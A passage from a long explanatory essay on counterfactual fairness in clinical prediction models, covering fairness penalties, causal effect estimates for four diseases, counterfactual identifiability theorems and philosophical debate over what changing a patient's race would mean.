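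The penalty compares scores on the logit scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The woman with heart failure scored 27% and might have scored 33% had she been white. The logits are −0.99 and −0.71, so the penalty would add about 0.08 to the loss at a weight of 1. It would add nothing if she would have been readmitted in only one of the two worlds.

### What the penalty achieved

In the results below, race and ethnicity are the sensitive attribute. The unfairness measure is the average pairing penalty per patient before weighting, so zero is best.

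| Weight of the penalty | AUROC, long stay | Unfairness, long stay | AUROC, death | Unfairness, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.851 | not reported | 0.893 | not reported |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.0106 | 0.856 | 0.0189 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.00111 | 0.820 | 0.00456 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.000111 | 0.800 | 0.000355 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.0000244 | 0.800 | 0.00000122 |

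For long stays, the measure fell by a factor of almost a thousand while AUROC stayed at about 0.844. The trade-off was harder for deaths, where a weight of 0.01 removed about 80% of the measured unfairness with little reduction in AUROC, but stronger penalties lowered AUROC to 0.800. More than a third of the total reduction for deaths was present at a weight of zero, so the pairing penalty cannot explain all of it.

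With the penalty weight at zero, Black patients' predicted chance of a long stay fell on average when the generator changed their race to any other while keeping the outcome the same. Other patients' predictions rose when it changed their race to Black. Modest penalties greatly reduced both differences. One of the racial groups was "unknown", with 3,593 patients and a death rate of 7.2%, compared with 2.3% overall. The generator could therefore calculate a patient's risk of death had their race been unknown, though that label describes the hospital's record-keeping more than the patient.

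The drop in unfairness is less surprising given how Pfohl and colleagues implemented the method. They gave the predictor the 128 latent numbers and the patient's race, but not the record itself, and computed the counterfactual score by changing the race and keeping the numbers the same. The predictor can then avoid the penalty by ignoring race and using only the latent numbers, which Lemma 1 of Kusner and colleagues permits.

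The same detail weakens the new criterion. Because the generator draws each counterfactual outcome at random, almost any combination of latent numbers will sometimes produce the same outcome in both worlds. A predictor that reduces the penalty to zero must therefore give nearly everyone the same score in both worlds, including people whose outcome would probably change with their race. Measured with the generator's counterfactuals, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness, and the criterion has largely lost its exemption for real differences in outcome.

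Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their generator "may differ arbitrarily from the true data generating process" even when both produce the same distribution of observed data, so a predictor that is fair according to the generator may actually be unfair. They do not guarantee identification even if their causal graph is correct. The same generator supplied the counterfactuals for both training and testing, so the fall in the measure from 0.0237 to 0.0000244 shows only that the training worked on that generator's counterfactuals.

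Later researchers have replaced the autoencoder with other generators. Kher and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*. They use neural networks meant to follow a given causal graph more faithfully, and estimate the distribution of the background variables separately for abduction. They argue that earlier penalties were only proxies for counterfactual fairness, and propose one that enforces the definition directly. They report a better balance between fairness and accuracy on synthetic and benchmark data.

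*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) instead uses a language model to rewrite each record, including health records, as if the sensitive attribute had been different. The prompt calls for changes only to features with a plausible causal pathway from the attribute, so the language model replaces the equations in determining what changes. Even if a rewritten record is plausible for a white patient, it may differ from the one that particular patient would have had if white. The study also excludes every patient for whom the language model returned no valid counterfactual, which could distort the results if those patients have unusual records.

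### Estimating averages instead

Kashyap and colleagues estimate the average direct, indirect and spurious effects of the standard fairness model. If that model is correct, the data determine these effects, but they are hard to estimate accurately with hundreds of mediators.

They used a doubly robust estimator, which combines models of the sensitive attribute with models of the outcome and can tolerate an error in one of the two sets. To test it, they simulated data with a separate neural network for each arrow of the standard fairness model. This let them generate the same artificial patients under both values of the attribute and calculate the true effects. The errors were already large with 500 mediators. With 750 mediators and 10,000 patients, the estimated direct effect was wrong by 79% on average and the indirect effect by 124%. With 100,000 patients, the errors were still 32% and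 53%.

Selecting features helped in most cases. Kashyap and colleagues shuffled each mediator's values among patients to see how much the prediction of the outcome got worse, and kept the 20% of mediators that mattered most. The average errors with 100,000 patients were:

| Mediators | Direct effect, all mediators | Direct effect, best 20% | Indirect effect, all mediators | Indirect effect, best 20% |
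|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 32% | 11% | 53% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 4% | 33% | 18% |
| 1,250 | 10% | 32% | 30% | 93% |
| 1,500 | 9% | 10% | 31% | 14% |
| 1,750 | 26% | 7% | 51% | 12% |

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that selection improved the estimates in four of the five settings. With 1,250 mediators it made them much worse, and adding patients did not help. The error in the indirect effect was 65% with 10,000 patients and 93% with 100,000. A likely reason is that selection discarded mediators that carried part of the effect. A mediator that predicts the outcome only weakly can still matter if race changes it a lot, or if there are hundreds like it. A hospital can't tell from its own data whether selection will improve its estimates or make them worse, because it doesn't know the true effects.

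These simulated data all followed the graph that the estimator assumes, so the errors come from estimation alone. In real records, hidden common causes and variables given the wrong role in the graph, such as visits treated as a confounder, would add more error.

### Four diseases

Kashyap and colleagues then applied the method to the records of about 5.3 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre and to Medicaid billing data on 25 million patients from 11 states. For each disease, they chose patients already at risk. For example, they predicted schizophrenia one year after a first diagnosis of psychosis, and heart attacks among people with ischemic heart disease.

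For heart attack, lupus and type 2 diabetes, the mediators were 768 numbers that summarized a patient's history. They came from a model with the Llama architecture, which the team trained on the Columbia records to predict the next event. A logistic regression then predicted the disease from these numbers, demographic variables and the number of visits. The schizophrenia model used 1,570 features from the Medicaid data, such as how often a condition appeared and how long a prescription lasted.

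A learned summary of a patient's whole history is likely to reflect how often the patient came to hospital, so the same information may enter the template as both a confounder and a mediator.

The effects below compare men with women for heart attack and lupus, and Black with white patients for diabetes and schizophrenia. An effect of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Disease | Direct effect in the data | Direct effect in the model | Indirect effect in the data | Indirect effect in the model |
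|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.008 | 0.153 |
| Lupus | −0.002 | −0.038 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.018 | 0.120 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

Being Black directly raised the chance of a schizophrenia diagnosis by 1.8 percentage points in the data and the chance of a positive prediction by 12 percentage points in the model. Kashyap and colleagues infer that the model relies on race more than a clinician might. They interpret the heart attack results as showing that the model has a direct bias against women that is absent from the data, and that it is tuned to typically male symptoms.

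Part of these increases may come from how the study measures them. It measures effects in the data on actual diagnoses, but effects in the model on yes-or-no predictions, using a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms. Suppose 20% of women and 40% of men belong to a high-risk group in which 4% have a heart attack, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Heart attacks then affect 1.2% of women and 1.9% of men, a difference of 0.7 points. A model that identifies the high-risk group perfectly and flags everyone in it will flag 20% of women and 40% of men. That difference of 20 points is almost thirty times as large, even though the model has added no bias.

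The study's results also provide a check on the direct effects. A model that does not receive a patient's sex cannot have a direct effect of sex, because changing sex while holding the mediators fixed leaves all of its inputs the same. Yet for models trained without race or sex, the estimated direct effects were 0.058 for heart attack, −0.089 for lupus and 0.047 for diabetes. These estimates must be wrong, and they are about as large as the effects reported for the ordinary models, or larger. The errors may come from the selection of mediators, since any influence through a discarded mediator will look direct. For schizophrenia, the estimate without race was 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, so the rise from 0.018 to 0.120 is the most credible of the four.

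### The direction of the indirect effects

The indirect effects that Kashyap and colleagues report seem to have the opposite sign from the one in their formula. The formula, which Plečko and Bareinboim also use, defines the total effect as the direct effect minus the indirect effect, but in the reported results the two add up to the total. For heart attack, the total is 0.226, which is 0.073 plus 0.153. A positive indirect effect should therefore mean that records typical of men, or of Black patients, raise the prediction.

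The paper's interpretation for heart attack, that records typical of men make a diagnosis more likely, agrees with this arithmetic. For diabetes and schizophrenia, the paper instead follows the formula and takes a positive number to mean that records typical of white patients make a diagnosis more likely. If the totals are right, the reverse is true. The size of the diabetes effect, 0.059, is the same on either reading, but a hospital trying to correct it would need to know which group's records raise the score.

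### The price of removing an effect

For heart attack, Kashyap and colleagues tried a range of remedies:

| Model | AUROC | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.812 | 0.073 | 0.153 |
| Race and sex omitted | 0.814 | 0.058 | 0.149 |
| Resampling to remove causal effects | 0.808 | 0.007 | 0.107 |
| Features chosen for accuracy and similarity between the sexes | 0.757 | −0.005 | 0.074 |
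| Features that differ least between the sexes | 0.695 | −0.006 | 0.027 |

Omitting race and sex changed almost nothing. Resampling, which averages predictions over adjusted distributions of sex and the mediators, removed the direct effect with hardly any loss in predictive performance. Reducing the indirect effect lowered performance much more. Cutting it to 0.027 required dropping the features that differed most between men and women, and AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who will have a heart attack above one who won't, fell from 0.812 to 0.695.

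AUROC treats the recorded diagnosis as correct. If clinicians miss heart attacks in women, as research cited by Kashyap and colleagues suggests, correctly giving those women high scores would lower a model's AUROC. Some of the measured loss may therefore not harm patients, though the data can't show how much.

No remedy worked best for every disease. For schizophrenia, selecting features for both accuracy and similarity removed the direct effect and gave an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.759 for the ordinary model. For diabetes, a penalty on all three effects brought the direct and indirect effects close to zero with an AUROC of 0.689, while the most accurate model reached 0.743 but kept both effects. Simple feature selection sometimes did better than methods designed for causal fairness. The paper suggests that entries in a health record overlap so much that a model can recover the information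 it needs from those that remain.

### Sample size, wrong equations and identification

Estimates like these can go wrong because there are too few patients, because the equations are wrong, or because no amount of data could determine the answer. A hospital needs to know which problem it has, since more records would fix only the first.

The Stanford data had almost three times as many features as patients. A diagnosis that occurs in one patient in 10,000 would appear in about 13 patients in the whole dataset. The expected number among the 5,202 Black patients would be only about 0.5, so the autoencoder would have almost no data for learning how race affects that diagnosis. About 104 of the Black patients died, and the 10% of the data that Pfohl and colleagues kept for testing would include roughly ten of those deaths. For Black patients, the AUROC for death was 0.899 with the ordinary network,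 0.862 with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 0.890 with a weight of 10. With so few deaths, these differences could easily be due to chance. Epic's data on 118 million patients would include about 11,800 people with a diagnosis this rare, which is enough to study it.

Training on more patients would not correct a wrong equation. If a prescription prevents deaths, an autoencoder whose causal graph has no arrow from the record to the outcome remains wrong however many patients it learns from. If visits are a mediator, treating them as a confounder gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Data can expose some of these errors. For example, the decoder assumes that two diagnoses are uncorrelated among patients with the same latent numbers, and a developer could check whether they are.

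As in the coin example, identification can fail even when the generator reproduces the data perfectly. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* that the data do not determine how the values of the background variables pair with the outcomes. With more than one latent number, the possible pairings include rotations.

Suppose a record holds two measurements, visits and severity, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two independent, normally distributed background variables, $U_1$ and $U_2$, produce them. In one model, the record is $(U_1, U_2)$ for everybody. In another, it is $(U_1, U_2)$ for white patients and $(-U_2, U_1)$ for Black patients, which rotates the background variables by 90 degrees. Rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of these variables, so the two models produce the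 same distribution of records in both groups.

Suppose a Black patient has a record of $(2, 0)$, meaning many visits and average severity. Under the first model, the record would have been the same had the patient been white. Under the second, $U_1$ is 0 and $U_2$ is −2, so a white version of the patient would have had an average number of visits and a very mild illness. Any other rotation angle would give a different counterfactual record. The autoencoder of Pfohl and colleagues starts from 128 normally distributed numbers, which can be rotated in many more ways than two numbers can.

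### When a deep generator can give a single answer

Recent work has found conditions that remove this freedom. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, prove that every counterfactual has a single answer if four assumptions hold:

- the causal order of the variables is known, though not necessarily every arrow
- the background variables are independent of one another
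- every combination of values has a positive probability density
- each variable always rises, or always falls, with its own background variable, whatever the values of the variables before it

The last assumption rules out both the reversed coin and the rotated record by requiring people to keep their rank, which is the same untestable assumption made in the clinic equations. If a variable has several components, like a scan or a block of laboratory results, those components also need an order.

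*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) avoids choosing such an order. Its generator turns noise into data by the route that moves it the least in total. This extends the idea of keeping one's rank to many dimensions, because the difference between two people never points in the opposite direction after the change. In the example above, this method would pick the model without the rotation. The theorem requires a known graph, continuous data and, in its main form, no hidden common causes.

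De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on points from ellipses, where the true counterfactuals are known. When there were no hidden common causes, its average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier method. They also generated chest X-rays as they might have looked had the patient's sex, race, age or disease been different. When they changed race, a classifier recognized the new race almost exactly as well as it recognizes race in real X-rays. They warn that such scores are not evidence of causal validity. The scores can show that an image resembles X-rays of white patients, but not that this patient's X-ray would have looked that way.

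According to *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026), methods that require each equation to be an optimal transport map, which moves the noise as little as possible, still give counterfactuals that depend on the starting distribution one picks for the noise. The theorem of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues uses a uniform distribution. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* also reports that differences between people in other characteristics can narrow the set of possible models and allow a test of a proposed class of equations. Without such differences, the set is as large as it can be.

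Others have looked for weaker assumptions. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, drop the requirement that each variable always rises or always falls with its background variable. They instead set conditions on how the background variable is recovered from each equation, and give a counterexample showing that being able to recover it is not enough alone to identify counterfactuals. *CEPAE* (2026), which presents a time-series method, accepts that its counterfactuals are not identified and argues that a small error may be good enough for some uses. Researchers can measure that error in a simulation, but not in a hospital, where the true counterfactuals are unknown.

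Vishnubhatla and colleagues distinguish abduction, which finds the background variables of a stated causal model, from running a generator backward, which finds an internal state that reproduces the record. The two coincide only if the generator was trained as part of the causal model. Otherwise, a hospital that uses the internal state of a large model already trained on health records as the background variables has no guarantee that this state represents anything about the patient that would have stayed the same in the counterfactual.

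Health records fit these theorems poorly because most of their entries are binary. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to data that are not smooth. Suppose 40% of Black patients and 30% of white patients test positive. If ranks are kept, three quarters of the Black patients who tested positive would still have tested positive if they had been white. But the Black patients who tested positive all have the same result, so the added noise alone would determine which of them keep it.

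*Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) deals with binary variables directly. If switching a cause on never switches any of its effects off, the counterfactual probability is a single value at one end of its bounds. Health records constantly violate this condition. Vaccination prevents disease, treatment prevents readmission, and race may add diagnoses to a patient's record while removing the tests that would have confirmed them.

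## What it would mean to change a person's race

Every method described so far sets a patient's race to another value and works out what follows. For the woman with heart failure, it is unclear what event would have made her white or when it would have happened, and her counterfactual score can depend on both.

### Why a counterfactual needs a definite change

Random assignment lets a drug trial vary the drug while the patients' other properties stay the same on average. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that this is how researchers distinguish a cause from a mere sign. If everyone who took the drug also became different in every other way, it would make no sense to ask whether the drug cured them or whether they would have recovered anyway. Likewise, to reason about what race causes, one has to be able to think of it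 as varying independently of a person's other properties.

Many statisticians conclude from this that race cannot be a cause. They define the effect of a treatment on a person $u$ as $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$, the difference between the person's outcome with the treatment ($t$) and without it ($c$). This definition requires that the same person could be in either condition. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, attributes the slogan "No causation without manipulation" to the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin. Holland argued in 1986 that no attribute can be a cause, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same person. On this view, the sentence "being Black raises the risk of readmission" can only describe a correlation across patients.

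Timing is a further problem, because a treatment happens at a particular moment and leaves everything before it unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann compares race with a presidential inauguration. Nobody could measure how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in 2017 would have affected Washington metro ridership while keeping the past the same, because much of the past would have had to be different for her to be inaugurated. Likewise, a 58-year-old who became white on arriving at the hospital would still have the schooling, jobs and medical care that she had as a Black woman. Adjusting for these differences does not isolate race either. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* cites an argument by Kaufman and Cooper that they all come after race, so a researcher who adjusts for them may remove part of the effect.

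Pearl and the economist James Heckman reject Holland's restriction, as do Clark and Madelyn Glymour in their 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes." They hold that one can define the effect of race by imagining an intervention that sets it, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Heckman accuses Holland of confusing a practical problem of measurement with a theoretical problem of definition. For example, no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what that experiment would involve, and smoking can still cause cancer.

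Kusner and colleagues also treat race as a cause. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) reports that they consider it counterproductive to deny this, because researchers can run experiments on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people disagree about what they perceive when they perceive race, so researchers first have to say what race is.

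The comparison with smoking only partly supports Pearl's side. Making people smoke is a well-defined intervention, even though researchers are not allowed to do it, but it is unclear what changing a person's race would mean.

### Too many possible changes

Weinberger argues that when people call race non-manipulable, the problem is often that there are too many ways to change it. One could change a person's appearance, other people's view of the person, or the way society treats the group. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi has imagined altering a fetus's genes. Each change is a different experiment and may have a different result.

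The woman with heart failure has a score of 27%, and patients who score 30% or more get a nurse visit. The counterfactual scores below are invented, but they show how the answer can depend on what changing her race means.

| What changes | What would differ in her record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Staff take her for white during this hospital stay | Tests and treatments ordered since admission | 29% |
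| Every clinician she has ever met took her for white | Also earlier diagnoses, referrals and prescriptions | 33% |
| She has lived in the social position of a white woman since birth | Also her housing, work, insurance and resulting illnesses | 19% |
| She also has different ancestry from conception | Also any inherited differences in risk | 20% |

In the second row, the score rises because her doctors would have found and recorded more of her illnesses. In the third row, it falls because she would have been healthier. The score is unfair by the counterfactual standard in every row, but to correct it, a hospital would have to raise it in the first two rows and lower it in the others. She would get a visit only in the second row.

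The philosopher James Woodward recommends that researchers speak of changing race only when they specify an intervention. Weinberger considers this a first step, since researchers must also show that the intervention is relevant to the complaint. A job applicant rejected last week is presumably not asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since she might then never have applied. Similarly, if a woman with heart failure had lived in better conditions since birth, she might never have developed the disease, and the hospital would have no readmission to predict.

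### Changing what a decision-maker perceives

The best-known experiments on racial discrimination don't change anyone's race. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported on what social scientists call an audit study, in which they sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, some typical of Black Americans and some of white Americans. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, recount that the white-sounding names brought 50% more invitations to interview. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than it helped those with Black-sounding names.

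*Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that many authors deny that race is a well-defined exposure but some accept an experiment in which researchers randomly assign a race to fictitious patients and watch how clinicians diagnose or treat them. The lupus experiment described earlier did the same with sex.

Greiner and Rubin set out the logic of such studies in 2011. They define the treatment as the race that the decision-maker perceives, so the decision-maker receives the treatment, rather than the applicant or patient. This deals with both of the statisticians' difficulties. A researcher can change the treatment by showing a doctor a different file. The treatment also begins at a definite time, when the doctor first perceives the patient's race, so whatever happened earlier can stay the same.

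The date also determines what an analyst may adjust for. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit in which an expert for the United States government analysed 20,059 records of traffic stops by a sheriff's office in North Carolina. The judge rejected the analysis partly because it did not adjust for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the police. By Greiner and Rubin's reasoning, an officer observes and describes that behaviour after seeing the driver, so the description may reflect discrimination. The same problem arises with a pain rating that a nurse records after meeting the patient.

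Considering a change in perceived race, rather than race itself, works well for analyzing one decision by one person. Greiner and Rubin say that much depends on being willing to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events", but most inputs to a readmission score are prior events. Weinberger shows why perceived race cannot replace race throughout a causal graph. Suppose race affects a job applicant's qualifications, which affect hiring. The employer's perception of the applicant's race cannot have caused qualifications the applicant already had. Similarly, a cardiologist's perception of the woman's race today did not cause the diabetes that another doctor diagnosed ten years ago.

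One could try to cover the past by changing every earlier perception as well, since Weinberger grants that much earlier disadvantage may have worked through other people's perceptions. This would mean changing the perceptions of teachers, landlords and employers as well as doctors, along with those of everyone who ever dealt with the woman's parents. The treatment would then no longer have a single date, which was what made the proposal attractive.

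### Changing a part of race, or a sign of it

Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016 that researchers think of race as "a bundle of sticks". Even if race as a whole cannot be changed, a study can change one of its elements, such as name, dialect or neighbourhood. A hospital could estimate how the woman's record would have looked had she lived in a mostly white neighbourhood, which is a concrete change because people can move house.

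Weinberger objects that the metaphor provides no rule for deciding which elements belong in the bundle and does not explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names as they did. They wanted names that would signal race to employers, so they consulted birth certificates and then surveyed people about which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately common among Black Americans but which respondents did not associate with Black people.

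Testing one element at a time can also miss their combined effect. Suppose the woman would have gone to a heart clinic three more times a year if it had been nearby and her insurance had covered it, but neither change would have been enough on its own. An audit that changed only her neighbourhood or only her insurance would find no effect. Kohler-Hausmann's objection goes further, because if race has its effects through how its elements fit together, changing one may alter what the others do.

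Weinberger proposes treating names and similar cues as signals of race. Let $C$ be the category, $S$ a signal that reliably tracks it, and $Y$ the outcome. If people in category $c$ normally show signal $s$ and people in category $c'$ show $s'$, an experimenter can test the effect of $C$ on $Y$ by changing the signal from $s$ to $s'$. In a hiring experiment, the experimenter chooses the name that the applicant would plausibly have had as a member of the other race, whereas an ordinary intervention would set the name without regard to its causes. The employer responds as if the applicant's race had changed, though it has not.

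Weinberger thinks that race, as a social status, is more than the signs by which people recognize it. Authenticity in paintings shows how a category and its signal can differ in this way. A buyer may pay a fortune for a painting because it is authentic. We can't turn a forgery into an original to see what happens to the price, but we can change the certificate. Authenticity has value only because people care about it, yet there is more to being authentic than having a certificate.

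The method gets harder to apply as the number of signals grows. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man spoke Clinton's words and copied her gestures, while a woman did the same for Donald Trump. Many spectators liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This does not necessarily show that Clinton suffered no disadvantage as a woman, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman. A fair test might have required the actor to smile less, and then to change other gestures too. Weinberger concedes that if the list of signals has no clear end, the claim that gender affected how viewers treated Clinton has no rigorous causal meaning.

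A résumé has few signals of race, while a health record may have hundreds, including the patient's address, insurance, language, hospital and earlier diagnoses. Even if someone rewrote them all consistently, the result would show only how a reader of the record would respond to a patient who seemed white, not whether the woman's heart would have been healthier. Weinberger offers signal manipulation for particular decisions in well-defined settings, and acknowledges that it cannot separate race from class.

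### Equalizing conditions instead of changing race

Epidemiologists often fit a regression that predicts an illness from race and other variables, and then have to explain what the coefficient for race means. Kohler-Hausmann quotes VanderWeele and Robinson as saying that there are "no reasonable hypothetical interventions on race". *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) offers an interpretation of the coefficient that does not require such an intervention. If the regression adjusts for social and economic circumstances early in life, the coefficient can, under certain conditions, measure how much of a racial inequality would remain if those circumstances had the same distribution in every group.

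Suppose that 60% of a hospital's Black patients and 20% of its white patients grew up poor, and that readmission rates are as follows:

| Group | Readmitted, grew up poor | Readmitted, did not grow up poor | Readmitted, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| White patients | 26% | 16% | 18% |

The gap between the groups is eight percentage points. If only 20% of the Black patients had grown up poor, and poverty itself accounts for the higher rates among those who did, their overall rate would have been $0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 20 = 22\%$. The gap would then have been four points, which is also the coefficient for race in a regression on race and childhood poverty. Governments can and do change poverty, so this imagined intervention is much more definite than a change of race.

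Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the remaining four points would stay the same. In a country where Black and white children were equally likely to be poor, being Black might mean something different and have different effects on health. The estimate is more reliable for a modest change in circumstances than for complete equality, because a fully equal society would be very different from the one that produced the data.

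The larger limitation for counterfactual fairness is that the calculation doesn't change anyone's race. It leaves the woman with heart failure as she is if she did not grow up poor. If she did, it can estimate the average risk for patients like her, but not the score she would have received as a white woman. A health department choosing between housing and clinics may need this kind of estimate, but the estimate cannot show whether one patient's prediction is counterfactually fair.

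VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss an interpretation that is closer to a change of race and requires stronger assumptions. Their abstract describes it as the joint effect of a person's physical appearance, the parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. This interpretation assumes that all of these could be changed, at least hypothetically, and that the data allow adequate adjustment for confounders. VanderWeele and Robinson acknowledge difficulties with it.

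### The objection from social construction

All of these proposals try to find something definite to change. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about manipulability has missed the main problem, which would remain even if researchers could change anything they liked. Like many social scientists, she holds that race is a social construction. Slavery, colonization, segregation and immigration law turned certain physical features into marks of social rank, and institutions still give them that meaning. If so, a person's race is partly their position in a set of social relations, without which skin colour would matter no more than freckles.

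Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, base an objection to causal graphs on the distinction between causes and constituents, which make a thing what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later, but two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than cause it. If one of the hydrogen atoms is removed, what remains is no longer water, so it would be a mistake to describe its behaviour as that of water with one hydrogen atom missing.

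Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and to believe that the pope is infallible. The rules of causal modelling would let a researcher replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for all Catholics and leave everything else unchanged, including the meaning of "Catholic" and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd because the practices help make Catholicism the religion it is. They make the same argument about sex, saying that much of what researchers draw as its effects is part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman.

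Applied to a clinical score, the argument runs as follows:

1. To test counterfactual fairness, one must set a patient's race to another value in a causal model.
2. The model gives a meaningful answer only if it is modular, so that one can change race without altering the equations of the other variables, and change any other variable without thereby changing race.
3. Social relations, such as where people can live and how institutions treat them, partly constitute race.
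4. The model includes some of those relations, or their traces in the record, as separate variables that race causes.
5. One cannot change a thing independently of what constitutes it, so the model is not modular.
6. The model therefore gives no meaningful answer about what the patient's score would have been.

Switching to perceived race does not avoid the conclusion. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) draws on psychological research suggesting that race affects how people see everything else about a person. In one study, people were more likely to regard a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as white if the person wore high-status clothes. Other studies found that Black-sounding names prompt beliefs about income and criminal records. Two files that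 differ only in the patient's race may therefore lead a doctor to picture patients who differ in other ways too. If both files say that the patient often misses appointments, the doctor may blame poor transport in one case and carelessness in the other.

Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by considering theories of what race is. If races do not exist, as some philosophers believe, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, they doubt that one can vary it apart from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. The theory that race is a biological essence would suit a causal model, but they regard it as scientifically outdated. Their treatment of social construction is too hasty, because money is also a social construction and one can still ask what a person would have done with more of it.

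The definition of counterfactual fairness keeps only the background variables fixed when a person's race is changed, although some writers say it implicitly assumes that everything else about the person stays the same.

This argument is a bigger problem for estimating the direct effect of race than for ordinary counterfactual fairness. To estimate the direct effect, an analyst has to hold race's other effects fixed, and so has to separate race from housing, insurance and much else. For ordinary counterfactual fairness, suppose that living in a segregated neighbourhood is an effect of being Black. Changing the woman's race would then change her neighbourhood through a structural equation. If living there is instead part of what being Black consists in, the same change would follow by definition. Her counterfactual score would be the same in both cases, as long as the resulting values were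 the same. Path-specific methods, which allow some effects of race and block others, depend much more on separating race from its effects correctly.

The same objection applies to the background variables. In the example of the man with diabetes, $U$ stood for his need for care and his readiness to seek it, and the calculation kept it at −2 when his race changed. If he is slow to seek care because of what it is like to be a Black patient, then his readiness is partly a matter of his race, and keeping it fixed means changing his race only partly. A modeller who accepts the third premise has to find something to hold fixed that race neither causes nor includes, which becomes harder as more of social life is counted as part of race.

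### Race as a summary of lower-level features

Mossé and colleagues accept that social relations may constitute race but deny that this makes causal models useless. They trace the problem to an unstated assumption that race and its constituents must appear in the same model. They solve it by using two models at different levels of detail.

A bird trained to peck at anything red illustrates how two causal models can describe the same thing at different levels of detail. In the detailed model, the variable is the exact shade, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise. In the simpler model, it is just red or blue. A function called an alignment, $\tau$, maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. No one can turn a red object blue without also changing its shade, so a single model containing both variables would not be modular. Using two models avoids this problem because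 modularity only has to hold within each one.

The simpler model counts as an abstraction of the detailed one if the alignment is causally consistent. For every intervention $i$ on the detailed model,

$$\tau(\text{result of } i \text{ in the detailed model}) = \text{result of } \tau(i) \text{ in the simpler model}$$

Changing an object from crimson to cyan stops the bird from pecking, and so does changing it from scarlet to turquoise. We can therefore accurately say that changing the object from red to blue stops the pecking, without specifying the shades.

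Race takes the place of the simple colour variable. The detailed model contains a person's appearance, ancestry and social circumstances, and the alignment assigns a race to each combination. Changing a person's race means changing these constituent features so that the alignment assigns a different race, just as changing a colour means changing its shade. The argument set out in premises therefore fails at its fourth step, because race and its constituents no longer have to appear as separate variables in the same model.

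Causal consistency is hard to satisfy. Total cholesterol, for example, combines several kinds of cholesterol, so the effect on the heart of lowering it by 20 points depends on which kind falls. Similarly, the invented scores for the woman with heart failure depend on which change is made. If they had all been between 32% and 34%, the hospital could have said that she would have scored about 33% had she been white. But they range from 19% to 33%, so "had she been white" does not specify a single score, even though each change may be clear on its own.

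Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, in which nearly all ways of changing race have effects close to their average. They consider it an open question whether any plausible alignment achieves even this across settings. A hospital could test part of it by estimating, for instance, whether changes in neighbourhood, insurance and treatment by staff all move a score in the same direction.

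In a résumé audit study, the employer has not yet decided whom to interview, so Mossé and colleagues can say that this decision is not part of what already constitutes the applicant's race. This argument is harder to apply to health records, which contain many decisions that doctors made years ago. Anyone who believes that treatment by institutions is part of race has to say, for each kind of entry, whether it is part of the patient's race or an effect of it.

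### The choices that remain

The abstraction framework does not determine which features constitute race. Mossé and colleagues cite one philosopher who includes employment, insurance and housing, while others count only appearance and ancestry. When different changes have different effects, someone also has to decide how to combine them. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, on a résumé may affect an employer's response more or less than replacing Greg with Jamal, and no statistical rule can determine how much each effect should count as discrimination.

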